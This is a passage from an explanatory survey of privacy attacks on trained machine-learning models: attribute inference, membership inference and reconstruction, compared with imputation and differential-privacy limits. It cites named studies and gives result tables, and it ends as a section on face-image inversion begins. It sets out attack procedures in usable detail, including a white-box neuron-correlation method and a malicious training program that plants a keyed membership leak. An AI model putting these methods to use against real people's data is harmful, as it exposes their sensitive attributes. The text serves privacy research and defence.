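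A classifier outputs probabilities, so its error can't be measured in months. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, adapted the rule by choosing the value whose loss is closest to the average training loss. This can give a different answer from choosing the value with the lowest loss. In the earlier logistic model example, Anna's loss was 0.313 without a home and 0.049 with one. If the average training loss were 0.3, the adapted rule would choose "no home", while the lowest-loss rule would choose "homeowner". The confidence-based rule that the same two researchers later tried on census and hospital records returns to choosing the value with the lowest loss.

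### Overfitting and influence

The rule favours members only if the model's errors are smaller on members than on other people. Yeom and colleagues calculated the advantage for the simplest case, an attribute with two equally common values. Let τ be the difference between the model's two predictions, which they call the attribute's influence. The guess is then whichever value gives the smaller error, and it goes wrong only when the model's real error is more than τ/2 in the wrong direction. If the errors follow bell curves with standard deviation σ_S for members and σ_D for everyone else, the advantage is

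Φ(τ / 2σ_S) − Φ(τ / 2σ_D)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a lender whose model has typical errors of 2 months on members and 4 months on others, this works out as follows.

| Influence of home ownership | Right for members | Right for others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 55% | 0.05 |
| 6 months | 93% | 77% | 0.16 |
| 20 months | almost 100% | 99.4% | 0.006 |

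If the attribute hardly affects the prediction, the model reveals little about it for anyone. If it has a very large effect, the guess is right for nearly everyone. In this example, the advantage never gets much above 0.16, however strongly the attribute affects the prediction. More overfitting raises this maximum, but only up to 0.5 for two equally common values, since a guesser who learns nothing about non-members is still right about half of them. The advantage leaves out what the model reveals about members and non-members alike. In the last row, the neighbour can tell whether almost any borrower owns a home, yet the advantage is close to zero.

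Yeom and colleagues tested this on decision trees and ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data, with three quarters used for training each time. One data set was the warfarin collection of 4,819 patients, with the two genes as the hidden attributes. The other covered 2,416 Netflix customers who had rated the film *Dragon Ball Z: Trunks Saga*. The model predicted a customer's rating of it from which of 17,769 other films they had rated, and the hidden attribute was whether they had rated a particular one of those films.

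On the warfarin data, the attribute advantage was lower than the membership advantage but still substantial, and it grew as the models overfitted more. In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) put the highest advantage in these experiments at 0.5. On the Netflix data, no method could infer the film effectively. This may be because one film among nearly 18,000 probably has very little influence on a predicted rating, but Yeom and colleagues could not vary overfitting and influence independently on this data, so the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

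A model can reveal which records it was trained on even without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues also wrote a malicious training program that adds a few scrambled copies of each training record, with labels determined by a secret key. Anyone with the key can scramble a candidate record the same way and check whether the model returns the labels that the key predicts. They tested this on image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. With large enough networks, the membership advantage was at least 0.9 on all three, while accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points. The digit classifiers were almost as accurate on new images as on their training images, so a check for overfitting would not have caught the leak.

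### Turning one kind of inference into the other

Someone with a method for guessing a hidden attribute can also use it to test whether a complete record was in the training data. They hide the attribute, run the method and answer "member" if the guess is right. The membership advantage of this test equals the attribute advantage of the method, because the two formulas count the same events. So a model that leaks attributes of its members, in this sense, also leaks their membership.

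Turning a membership test into an attribute guesser is less direct. For an attribute with m possible values, the guesser picks a value at random, puts it into the record and runs the test. If the test classifies the record as a member, the guesser names that value, and otherwise it gives no answer. Yeom and colleagues proved that the guesser's attribute advantage is the test's membership advantage divided by m.

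A good membership test can't always fill in a missing value. One of the tests in the paper calls an image a member if its loss is below the average training loss. On CIFAR-10, this test found more than 99% of members, and 69.4% of the images it picked out were members. Members and non-members were equally numerous, so it must also have picked out about 44% of the non-members, which makes its advantage about 0.55. Suppose a test on borrowers' records were equally good, and gave the same result whichever value the neighbour put in for home ownership. The neighbour would then name the right value for about 50% of members and 22% of non-members, an attribute advantage of 0.28. The guesses for members would be no better than tossing a coin, so the whole advantage would come from making no guess for many non-members.

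Yeom and colleagues also built another version, which runs the test on every possible value and returns the most common of the accepted values. It did better than the error-weighing rule on the warfarin data. The patient's dose helps this version separate the values, since a dose may fit one genotype and not another.

### What differential privacy guarantees

If training satisfies differential privacy with strength epsilon (ε), swapping one record for another changes the probability of ending up with any particular model by a factor of at most e^ε. Yeom and colleagues used this to prove that no membership test can have an advantage above

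e^ε − 1

Any attribute guesser can be used as a membership test with the same advantage, so the limit on membership advantage also applies to attribute inference. At an epsilon of 0.1, the limit is 0.105. At 0.69 it reaches 1, the highest possible advantage, so it guarantees nothing at or above that epsilon.

Later limits are tighter. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit on the share of correct guesses of e^ε / (e^ε + 1), plus a tiny allowance for the chance that the guarantee fails. This limit is 73% at an epsilon of 1, but above 99% at 10, a value that developers of deep networks often accept. Kulynych and colleagues replaced the single number epsilon with a curve that gives, for each false-positive rate, the highest share of members that any membership test could detect.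 They proved that if someone could guess an attribute with probability b without the model, their probability of guessing it with the model is at most the curve's value at a false-positive rate of b. This holds even if the guesser knows every other record in the data.

They applied the result to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has an epsilon of 10.6. A standard analysis limits how much the published data can improve a guess to just over 99 percentage points, while theirs limits it to 52. Their limit is far lower for a rare attribute, such as a disease that one person in 10,000 has. These figures measure improvement over a guess made without the published data, as in the definition that Yeom and colleagues set aside.

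Actual attacks fall well short of such limits. Jayaraman and Evans trained logistic regression classifiers with differential privacy on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, each reduced to 50 numbers, and tried to infer five randomly chosen features one at a time. With the simplest way of adding up epsilon over the training steps, the attribute advantage was 0.005 at an epsilon of 10, with a margin of error larger than that figure, and 0.093 at an epsilon of 1,000. The first result is not very reassuring, because at an epsilon of 10 or less the classifiers were right about 1% of the time, no better than guessing among 100 classes. At 1,000 they were about as accurate as a classifier trained without privacy protection. Jayaraman and Evans also stress that such experiments show only the least that a model leaks, since someone may find a better attack.

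### True records and near copies

Testing for membership is usually easier than filling in a missing value. Researchers evaluate membership tests on members from the training data and non-members from a test set, and any two people in this pool tend to differ in many features. But the neighbour has to choose between Anna's real record and a copy with one value changed. Zhao and colleagues call the ability to make this distinction strong membership inference, and argue that attribute inference is impossible without it.

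They first proved that a membership test can work well against distant non-members but be useless against near copies of training records. Suppose a classifier has memorised each training record's label, gives the same label to everything close to that record, and answers arbitrarily elsewhere. Guessing "member" whenever the classifier is right gives an advantage of at least 0.25 against distant non-members if there are two classes, and up to about 0.5 if there are many. The advantage against near copies is zero, because the classifier is right about them as well.

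Their second theorem states that an attribute guesser with a real advantage would give a strong membership test with nearly the same advantage. The proof has a gap because it treats a near copy of a member and a random stranger as interchangeable, since both look like ordinary records from the population. A guesser who can query the model may be able to tell them apart. The guesser who stays silent about non-members does so, and has a positive attribute advantage even when the membership test it uses can't separate members from near copies at all. The idea behind the theorem still holds for anyone who wants the right value and not just a high score, because if the model responds the same way to every completion of Anna's record, it can't help her neighbour choose between them.

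To see how real classifiers behave, Zhao and colleagues used three sources of data:

- check-ins on the social network Foursquare, with 467 yes-or-no features and 30 classes,
- shopping records with 599 yes-or-no features, sorted into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes, and
- CIFAR images reduced to 50 numbers, with 20 or 100 classes.

They made near copies by changing a few features of a training record, and ran five published membership tests on them. On the check-in data, the test that uses the loss had an AUC of about 0.7 when the copies differed in ten features, but stayed close to 0.5 when they differed in one to three. Support vector machines and logistic regression showed the same pattern as neural networks. The tests worked at smaller distances on random forests, which overfitted more, but not when only one feature differed. Training one of the tests on near copies did not help. Changing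 features at random can produce a combination that no real person would have, but that ought to make the copies easier to spot, so it strengthens the result.

Next, Zhao and colleagues hid the 15 most informative features of each shopping or check-in record, which leaves 32,768 possible completions. For the images, they hid five features and divided each into up to ten ranges. They tried every completion and kept the one that a membership test rated most likely to be in the training data. The table shows results for the test that uses the loss. In the approximate column, a guess is successful if it is no further from the truth than a random guess is on average, which means at most seven mistakes for 15 yes-or-no features.

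| Data | Membership AUC | Advantage, all hidden features right | Advantage, one hidden feature | Advantage, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check-ins, 30 classes | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.103 |
| Shopping, 2 classes | 0.52 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 0.72 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR, 100 classes | 0.84 | 0.001 | not tested | 0.033 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that exact attribute inference on classifiers is infeasible. Their results support this for 15 features at once, where a small improvement in guessing each feature would rarely make all 15 guesses correct. With a single hidden feature, the leak was small but not negligible. One of the other methods they tried reached an advantage of 0.092, about the same as Jayaraman and Evans found for classifiers with very weak privacy protection, and three times the original warfarin gap.

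The approximate guesses did better, with a best result of 0.161 on the check-in data. Their advantage also depended on overfitting. On the shopping data with 100 classes, it fell from 0.118 with 20,000 records to 0.026 with 200,000, which reduce overfitting. The exact advantage stayed at about 0.005 or less throughout. But an approximate guess can easily succeed by chance, since random answers to 15 yes-or-no questions contain at most seven mistakes half the time. An advantage of 0.161 means that the guess succeeded 16 percentage points more often for members than for non-members, which would seldom reveal a particular fact about a particular person.

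These results look very different from those on the warfarin data, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the kind of outcome the guesser knows. A dose in milligrams or a repayment time of 32 months can fit one candidate value much better than another. A class label carries less information, so many ways of filling in a record may fit it equally well.

### From a membership test to whole training records

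What if a membership test were good enough to reject near copies? Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proved that a sufficiently exact test can recover whole training records, with no known features to start from. Their setting gives the person making the inference, whom they call the adversary, a great deal of power:

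1. The adversary designs a family of data distributions. Chance selects one of them, and the adversary learns which.
2. The adversary draws a list of n²/δ candidate records from it, where n is the size of the training set and δ is a small number that controls the risk of failure.
3. The training set consists of n random draws from this list. The learning algorithm sees only these n records.
4. The adversary receives the trained model, runs the membership test on every candidate and keeps those that it accepts.

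The theorem assumes that the test accepts, on average, at least a share q of the training records, with δ small compared to q, and that it accepts any given candidate outside the training set with probability at most of the order of δ²/n². Then, with probability 1 − O(δ), the adversary keeps only real training records, and the expected number it keeps is of the order of q·n. The result holds for any learning algorithm and any test that meets these conditions.

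For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the list has 10 million candidates, and the false-positive rate must be on the order of 1 in 100 million. At that rate, the expected number of false positives is 0.1, so there is roughly a 10% chance of keeping any wrong record. A test that wrongly accepted one non-member in 1,000 would return about 10,000 wrong records along with at most 1,000 right ones. The list has to be this long so that the training set rarely contains the same candidate twice.

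Someone guessing a missing attribute has a much shorter list of candidates. If Anna's income falls into one of ten bands, a false-positive rate of about 1% would give similar confidence. But nine of those ten candidates are near copies of her record, and the theorem assumes that the test keeps its low error rate on every candidate. The tests that Zhao and colleagues tried did not meet this assumption. Tests for incomplete records have the same problem, since they have to fill the gap before they can evaluate the record.

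Letting the adversary design the distribution is a strong assumption, but Levi and Dagan show that some version of it is necessary for the result. If the distribution were known in advance, a learning algorithm could check whether its data looked like that distribution and, if so, output an answer prepared beforehand. That answer would be accurate and reveal almost nothing about the training records. So the hard distribution has to depend on the algorithm. For the learning problem they study in detail, which amounts to estimating an average, the adversary does not need to know the exact distribution, and a moderate number of fresh samples is enough.

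That problem also yields their broadest result. Any algorithm that is accurate on every distribution, and uses close to the minimum number of records needed for that accuracy, must be vulnerable to reconstruction on at least one distribution. An efficient procedure can then recover a constant fraction of the training set, even if the number of possible records is extremely large. The proof requires the number of features per record to grow at least as fast as n^8, where n is the number of training records. For 1,000 training records, that is 10^24 features, ignoring constants.

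## Census and hospital records: the model compared with ordinary imputation

Most of the sensitive records that lenders and hospitals hold are rows in a table, with a column for each attribute. In 2022 two groups used trained classifiers to guess a hidden column of such tables and reached opposite conclusions. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, found that publishing a classifier can give an outsider a significant advantage in guessing the hidden values. Jayaraman and Evans found that black-box methods rarely reveal anything an outsider could not have guessed without the classifier. The two procedures were nearly the same, but the first group compared its results with uninformed guessing and the second with imputation.

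### A rule with three cases

In the method of Mehnaz and colleagues, the outsider has black-box access and knows a person's true label and all their attributes except one. The outsider puts each possible value of the hidden attribute into the record, runs the classifier, and notes the predicted label and its probability, called the confidence. The guess then depends on how many of the values lead to the true label:

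- If only one value does, the outsider chooses it.
- If several do, the outsider chooses the one with the highest confidence.
- If none does, the outsider chooses the value with the lowest confidence, on the reasoning that the classifier should be least sure of a wrong answer when the rest of the record is right.

For a classifier with two labels, this rule always picks the value with the lowest loss. Let p be the probability the classifier assigns to the true label. The classifier predicts the true label with confidence p when p is above 0.5, and otherwise predicts the other label with confidence 1 − p. In all three cases the rule therefore chooses the value with the largest p, which has the smallest loss because the loss is −log p. Like any search that minimises the loss over every candidate, the rule ignores how common each value is.

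With three or more labels, the two rules can differ. Suppose one value gives the true label a probability of 0.40 and two other labels 0.30 each, while another value gives the true label 0.45 and one other label 0.55. Only the first value makes the classifier predict the true label, so the three-case rule selects it, but the second has the lower loss.

Mehnaz and colleagues also built a version for classifiers that return a label without any probability. It collects the records for which exactly one value of the hidden attribute makes the classifier return the true label, and treats that value as correct. It then trains a new model on these records to predict the hidden attribute from the other attributes and the label, and applies it to everyone. Rounding or hiding the probabilities, which had spoiled the reconstructed faces in 2015, has no effect on this version. But the outsider needs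 the labels and known attributes of the whole training set, not just one person's.

The researchers trained decision trees and neural networks on three data sets, using BigML, the company whose public trees Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart had inverted. The Adult data come from the 1994 US census. The classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the hidden attribute was whether the person was married. In the General Social Survey, the hidden attribute was the answer to the question about X-rated films, and in the steak survey it was age group or alcohol use. The table shows the decision tree results for the two larger data sets.

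| Data | Method | Accuracy | Positive predictive value | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Always guess "single" | 52.0% | – | 0% |
| Adult | 2015 black-box method | 61.3% | 88.1% | 22.4% |
| Adult | Three-case rule | 70.3% | 86.0% | 45.4% |
| Adult | Label-only version | 70.1% | 86.4% | 44.8% |
| General Social Survey | Always guess "no" | 80.2% | – | 0% |
| General Social Survey | 2015 black-box method | 77.7% | 20.5% | 4.3% |
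| General Social Survey | Three-case rule | 61.3% | 25.4% | 49.4% |
| General Social Survey | Label-only version | 48.2% | 21.1% | 59.1% |

On the General Social Survey, the three-case rule found about half of the people who had watched such a film, but only a quarter of its "yes" guesses were right, compared with 19.8% for "yes" guesses made at random. The tree had learned little that could leak, since it predicted how happy people were in their marriages with 66.3% accuracy, and always answering "very happy" would have scored 64.4%.

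The Adult results look much stronger, but the published counts match those from a simple rule that guesses "married" for everyone who earns more than $50,000 and "single" for everyone else. Of the 35,222 people in the training data, 8,773 earned more than $50,000, and 7,565 of those were married. Against the neural network, the label-only version guessed "married" for 8,773 people and was right about 7,565 of them. Mehnaz and colleagues also report that income accounted for 100% of the importance of all attributes in the model that made these guesses. The simple rule is right for 70.1% of people, and the three-case rule on the decision tree improved on it by 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who suspects that high earners are more often married could apply the simple rule without the classifier. The rule also explains why the label-only version lost almost no accuracy when the researchers hid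 nine other attributes from it.

In 75 of the steak survey's 331 records, only one age group led the tree to the person's real steak preference, and that age group was correct 72 times. Age and income are weak predictors of how someone likes their steak. A neural network trained on the same survey got 34% of the preferences right, but the tree got 96% right on its own training records, so the tree must have largely memorised them. This is a leak of individual records, like those the 2015 experiments found in trees. On the two larger data sets, by contrast, Mehnaz and colleagues found that their methods worked equally well on records kept out of training.

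### Imputation as the point of comparison

Jayaraman and Evans built two large tables because they considered the usual ones too small for realistic tests. Census19 has 1,676,013 people from a 2019 survey by the US Census Bureau, with 12 features such as age, education, occupation and disabilities. Its classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000, roughly the old $50,000 threshold adjusted for inflation. Texas-100X has 925,128 patients from 441 Texas hospitals, and its classifier predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Each classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on 50,000 random records from its table. The census network correctly classified 86% of new records. The hospital network overfitted considerably, correctly classifying 61% of its training records and 46% of new ones.

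The imputation baseline was also a neural network, trained on auxiliary records to predict the hidden attribute from the known ones. The table gives the share of correct guesses for four hidden attributes.

| Method | Census: gender | Census: race | Hospital: gender | Hospital: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
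| Membership test on each value (Yeom and colleagues) | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Lowest loss | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Three-case rule | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Lowest loss weighted by imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

Except for gender in the census data, the three methods that rely on the model did no better than always guessing the most common value, and imputation beat them. The 6% accuracy for race is worse than the 14% expected from picking one of the seven categories at random. This is probably because the classifier was slightly more confident when a record contained some rare category, so the search assigned that category to nearly everyone. The same fault caused Anna's runaway income.

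Multiplying the classifier's probability by the imputation network's probability gave the best results, but they were only 1 to 5 points better than imputation alone. Even that gain may come from the person's label rather than from the classifier. Imputation, as Jayaraman and Evans define it, uses a person's other attributes but not their label, while the combined method uses both. An outsider with labelled auxiliary records could give the label to the imputation network directly.

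### Reading the network's hidden units

Average accuracy can hide the most important harm, that someone could confidently identify a few people with a rare and sensitive value. Jayaraman and Evans therefore also ranked 10,000 people from the training data by how likely each was to have the sensitive value, and counted how many of the top 100 had it. The value was Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital data (28% of patients) and Asian race in the census data (about 6% of people). The lowest-loss score did no better than chance on either dataset, and 28 of its top 100 in the hospital data were Hispanic.

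They then tried white-box access. Their method looks for units inside the target network (its neurons) whose activation, meaning the number the unit passes on, goes with the sensitive value:

1. Take auxiliary records of patients whose ethnicity is known, and set the ethnicity to "Hispanic" in all of them.
2. Run these records through the target network and note every unit's activation.
3. For each unit, compute the correlation between its activation and whether the patient really was Hispanic. Keep the ten units with the highest correlation.
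4. Set each candidate's ethnicity to "Hispanic" too, run the record, and take the average activation of the ten units, weighted by their correlations. The higher the average, the more likely the patient is Hispanic.

Because every record has the same value in the ethnicity field, any difference in activation has to come from the other attributes. The score is therefore another way of guessing ethnicity from the known features. The target network provides a set of measurements it has already learned from 50,000 patients, and a few auxiliary records are enough to find the useful ones. The strongest unit had a correlation of 0.39 with real ethnicity.

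The next table shows the positive predictive value for Hispanic ethnicity among the top 100. The black-box and white-box rows use a small decision tree to combine the model's score with imputation.

| Method | 5,000 auxiliary records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| With black-box access | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| With white-box access | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

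With 5,000 auxiliary records, the model adds no measurable improvement, since the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 is well within the margin of error of about 0.05. With 50 records, imputation does slightly worse than picking patients at random, and using the model's units doubles imputation's success. The units' own score hardly changes with the amount of auxiliary data (0.49, 0.52 and 0.47).

Part of the gap at the small sizes may come from a weak baseline. A neural network is a poor choice for learning from 50 records, and on the census data the imputation network's predictive value was 0.91 with 5,000 records, 0.25 with 500 and 0.55 with 50. It did worse with 500 records than with 50, so it is unstable, and a simple regression or a table of frequencies might have come closer to the 0.73 to 0.87 that white-box access achieved there. Still, the classifier also helped when the outsider had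 many unrepresentative records. With 5,000 patients from the hospitals with the fewest patients, where only about a fifth were Hispanic, imputation reached 0.44 and the units alone reached 0.49.

### Whose records the units reveal

All the candidates in these tests were members, so the table cannot show whether membership made them easier to guess. Jayaraman and Evans tested this by removing people from the training data. They looked for patients whose probability of being Hispanic was below 0.3 according to imputation but whose score from the units was above 0.9. Each run had about 76 such patients, of whom about 39 were Hispanic. Releasing the model would seem to harm these 39 most.

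They removed those 39 patients from the training data and retrained the network. About 23 of them still met both conditions, although the new network had never seen their records, and about 11 other patients now met them too. Some turnover was likely anyway, because retraining changes a network somewhat even on the same data. If the network had been storing these patients' ethnicity, nearly all of the 39 should have stopped meeting the conditions.

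Jayaraman and Evans also trained the networks with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1, which is fairly strong protection. The hospital network's accuracy on new records fell from 46% to 30%, while the census network's stayed at 86%. The white-box method worked as well as before. With 50 auxiliary records, its predictive value for Hispanic ethnicity rose from 0.50 without privacy to 0.52 with it. For Asian race it rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and the average correlation of the ten best units rose from 0.29 to 0.38. They suggest that the noise added in training may happen to strengthen the link between some units and the sensitive value.

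This is compatible with the proof that differential privacy limits attribute advantage, because the difference between members and non-members was tiny. With the hospital network, the units' predictive value was 0.49 for members and 0.48 for non-members. The guarantee does not limit the gain over imputation with 50 auxiliary records, which was about 0.22. The small difference between members and non-members is weak evidence that the units reveal a population pattern, because these networks were trained with differential privacy, which keeps the two groups close. The removal experiment is better evidence because it used ordinary training. Whether revealing such a pattern is a privacy breach is the same question as in the warfarin case.

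### How good is the outsider's data?

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz argue in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (USENIX Security 2025) that this comparison favours imputation, because an outsider rarely has records that match a hospital's private data. They distinguish ideal imputation, which uses auxiliary data from the same distribution as the private data, from practical imputation, which uses data from a different distribution. In their view, an attack on a model reveals something if it beats practical imputation, even if it can't beat ideal imputation.

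They tested this on the Adult data, where one of the two marital statuses made up 52% of the training records. They lowered its share in the auxiliary data in steps from 50% to 10%. At 10% and 20%, imputation did worse than the three-case rule, which scored 70.0%, whether imputation had 100 auxiliary records or 5,000. Imputation did better than the rule only when the shares in the auxiliary data were close to those in the training data.

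This supports the view, which the two sides mostly share, that a classifier can stand in for population knowledge the outsider lacks. It is less convincing as a defence of the three-case rule. Official statistics show how many people are married, so an outsider could notice a married share of 20% and reweight the data. On these records the rule also does almost nothing beyond guessing "married" for high earners, which takes no auxiliary data.

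### Why some groups are easier to guess

Mehnaz and colleagues found that their success varied between groups. On the Adult data, the label-only version guessed marital status correctly for 85.9% of women and 62.4% of men. They considered the classifier's accuracy as an explanation, since it was higher for women, but it did not account for the differences between racial groups. The guesses against that network depended only on income, so the gap between men and women reflects how often income and marital status go together in each group.

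Kabir and colleagues investigated this more systematically by drawing 19 training sets from each of two large tables, Census19 and Texas-100X, and varying the correlation between the hidden attribute and the label. Once the correlation exceeded about 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction, the guesses became more accurate as it grew stronger. When they raised the correlation for women and lowered it for men in the same training set, the hidden attribute became easier to guess for women and harder for men.

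An outsider can't calculate this correlation without knowing the hidden values, but can estimate which groups have a strong one. The outsider tries "married" and then "single" in each person's record and plots the classifier's two confidences against each other, using only people whose label the classifier gets right both times. They then fit one line for high earners and another for low earners. If marriage and income are strongly correlated in a group, "married" raises the confidence for high earners and lowers it for low earners, so the lines point in different directions. The wider the angle between them, the easier the group's marital status should be to guess.

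On census data divided into 51 states and districts, ranking the groups by this angle closely matched ranking them by how well the guesses worked, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 for the two methods. The researchers had set the groups' correlations themselves, in even steps from 0 to −0.50, so the differences were cleaner than real ones would be. On the hospital data the rank correlations were about −0.92, so the ranking was nearly reversed. Kabir and colleagues count a reversed ranking as potentially useful, but an outsider without the answers could not tell that it was reversed.

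The Adult data are unmodified, so they give the most realistic test. The outsider uses the angles to choose which occupations to target, and guesses only for people in those occupations.

| Share of people targeted | Three-case rule | Ideal imputation | Practical imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70.0% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| Half | 72.4% | 77.7% | 69.7% |
| A quarter | 74.8% | 79.8% | 63.9% |
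| A tenth | 81.6% | 81.5% | 65.2% |

When the outsider also used type of employment, race and sex to choose the tenth, the three-case rule was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.9% for ideal imputation. On the hospital data, an outsider who used five attributes to pick about one patient in a hundred was right every time with the three-case rule and 78.4% of the time with ideal imputation. But the outsider chose targets separately for each method, so the figures describe different people, and high accuracy in a chosen group may be partly due to the group being uniform. For example, if four in five members of an occupation are married, always guessing "married" is right 80% of the time.

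As a defence, Kabir and colleagues removed records from the groups with strong correlations until every group matched the weakest one. This closed the gap between men and women, kept about two thirds of the training data, and left the classifiers about as accurate as before. In the most exposed state, the three-case rule's success fell from 73.8% to 62.9%.

### The role of a record's neighbours

In a 2026 follow-up, Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*, tried to predict which individual people an outsider would guess correctly. They treat two training records as neighbours if they have the same label and differ by less than 5 in total. Every category that differs adds 1 to the total, and every numerical difference counts in standard deviations. For each record they then calculate

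similarity = (neighbours with the same hidden value as this record) / (all its neighbours)

They call a record vulnerable if the share of similar records with the same value is higher than that value's overall share. Suppose 30% of borrowers are homeowners and Anna is one of them. If 60% of the borrowers similar to her are homeowners, she counts as vulnerable, but if only 20% are, she doesn't. The calculation requires everyone's true values, so the lender can do it but the neighbour can't.

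It uses no classifier, yet it predicted accurately whether attacks on the classifier would succeed. Its predictions for the three-case rule were right for 87.9% of the census records, 94.3% of the hospital records and 97.4% of the Adult records. For the label-only version, they were right for about 98% or more of the records in all three datasets.

In the census and hospital tests, the two hidden values were equally common, so a record was vulnerable if most of its neighbours shared its value. Nearest-neighbour imputation, which guesses the majority value among the neighbours, would be right about exactly the same people. The most exposed people were those who resembled their neighbours. If the guesses had depended on dips in the loss around individual records, as one would expect if the model had memorised them, the most exposed people would have been unusual ones, like the Anna who repaid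 on a low income.

To test whether neighbours cause the success, Kabir and colleagues chose 100 people at random from the census data, made half of each person's neighbours married and half single, and trained a new network for each person. The three-case rule then guessed 51 of the 100 correctly and the label-only version 49, which is no better than random guessing. If each person's own record stayed in the training data, as the description implies, it did not visibly improve the guesses. With only 100 people, though, chance alone moves the result by about 5 points either way, so the experiment could not have detected an advantage as small as the 3 points in the warfarin study.

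An outsider can imitate the method by randomly changing some of a person's attributes to create artificial neighbours, then comparing the classifier's confidences on them. This worked fairly well on the Adult data, where the three-case rule was right for 83% of the quarter of people with the highest scores, compared with 70% overall. On the census data it was right for 70% of the top quarter, compared with 66% overall, so the scores were of little use to the outsider in choosing whom to target.

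Population patterns also explain most successful guesses when the attacker has a published table instead of a classifier. In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) ran fourteen attacks against tables from thirteen programs that generate artificial records or disguise real ones. They ran each attack on people in the original data and on others from the same population, and found that most of the success carried over to the others. However, two tables that were equally revealing about people outside the original data could differ eightfold in memorisation. One diffusion-based generator concentrated the risk on unusual people, as memorisation would. So finding that one classifier reveals only population patterns is weak evidence about another, and each needs its own comparison of people in its training data with people outside it.

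### Lowering the guesses to the level of imputation

Kabir and colleagues used the similarity measure to design a training method called VESL. It divides the training data into five parts. For each hidden value, such as "married", every part gets equal numbers of vulnerable and other records, with records repeated where one group is too small. VESL trains a network on each part from the same starting weights and averages the five sets of weights into one network. It repeats this with five random divisions, and the five resulting networks vote on each prediction. Because a person's neighbours are scattered over different parts, no network is trained on the full cluster that made the person's hidden value easy to guess.

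The table shows how often the guesses were right, followed by the classifier's accuracy at its own task on new records.

| | Census | Adult | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses: imputation | 65.8% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Guesses: three-case rule, ordinary training | 66.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Guesses: three-case rule, VESL | 37.0% | 62.8% | 55.6% |
| Guesses: label-only version, ordinary training | 69.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
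| Guesses: label-only version, VESL | 35.1% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| Classifier accuracy, ordinary training | 79.4% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, VESL | 76.4% | 79.1% | 76.1% |
| Classifier accuracy, hidden column left out | 78.5% | 82.0% | 76.6% |

With VESL, both methods do worse than imputation on every data set. On the census data the guesses are wrong so often that an outsider would do better to reverse them, but the reversed guesses are right at most 64.9% of the time, just under the rate for imputation. VESL lowers the classifier's accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Another version, which answers each query with one of the five networks at random, lowers it by up to 7 points.

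It is doubtful that VESL gives much protection, because the attacks on ordinary classifiers were already about as accurate as imputation. The label-only version was 1 to 4 points better than imputation, and the three-case rule was slightly worse on the hospital data. VESL therefore removes only those few points from an outsider who can impute. On the census records, the lowest-loss method weighted by imputation was right for 64.35% with ordinary training and 64.04% with VESL, compared with 64.05% for imputation alone.

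Leaving the sensitive column out of the training data is also simpler, and it gave more accurate classifiers than VESL on all three data sets. The outsider then has no field in which to try different values. Kabir and colleagues reply that removing a column is not always feasible, and that networks trained with VESL still use it. They also found that VESL made the classifiers fairer: the equalised odds difference, which measures how far a classifier's error rates differ between groups such as married and single people, fell from 0.31–0.38 to 0.03–0.07. Fairness may be the better reason to use VESL, but a hospital choosing between the two methods would need to know the equalised odds difference for a classifier trained without the column.

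## Blurred and masked faces: searching only among realistic images

A 64-by-64-pixel colour photograph contains 12,288 numbers, and blocking out the middle of the face can remove thousands of them, far too many to recover by trying every value, as one can with a census column. Gradient descent can handle that many, but in 2015 it gave good likenesses only for a network without hidden layers. In *The Secret Revealer* (2020), Yuheng Zhang, Ruoxi Jia and colleagues made it work on deep face recognisers by restricting the search to images that look like faces. The attacker has the target model, a person's name and, in most of the tests, a blurred or masked photograph of that person.

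### Why descent on the pixels gives noise

For comparison, Jia and colleagues ran the 2015 method on three deep networks. The networks assigned the finished images to the right person, so the search met its own objective. But the images showed only meaningless patterns, and a second face recogniser almost never identified the right person from them.

Very few settings of 12,288 numbers look like a photograph, and the gradient mostly points away from them. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this on a face recogniser in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. They used part of an image-generating model to estimate which small changes turn a photograph into another natural-looking image, then calculated how much of the gradient lay in those directions. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and those directions was 0.175, hardly more than for a random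 direction. Only about 3% of the gradient's squared length lay in them, so nearly all of each step goes into changes that don't keep the image natural-looking. Thousands of these tiny changes can together push the probability of a name close to 1.

A second reason is that the network may never have learned the whole face. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues point out in *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022) that a classifier needs only some combination of features that no other class shares. If only one person in the training data has both a beard and round glasses, the network can ignore the shape of his nose.

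### Searching over a code instead of the pixels

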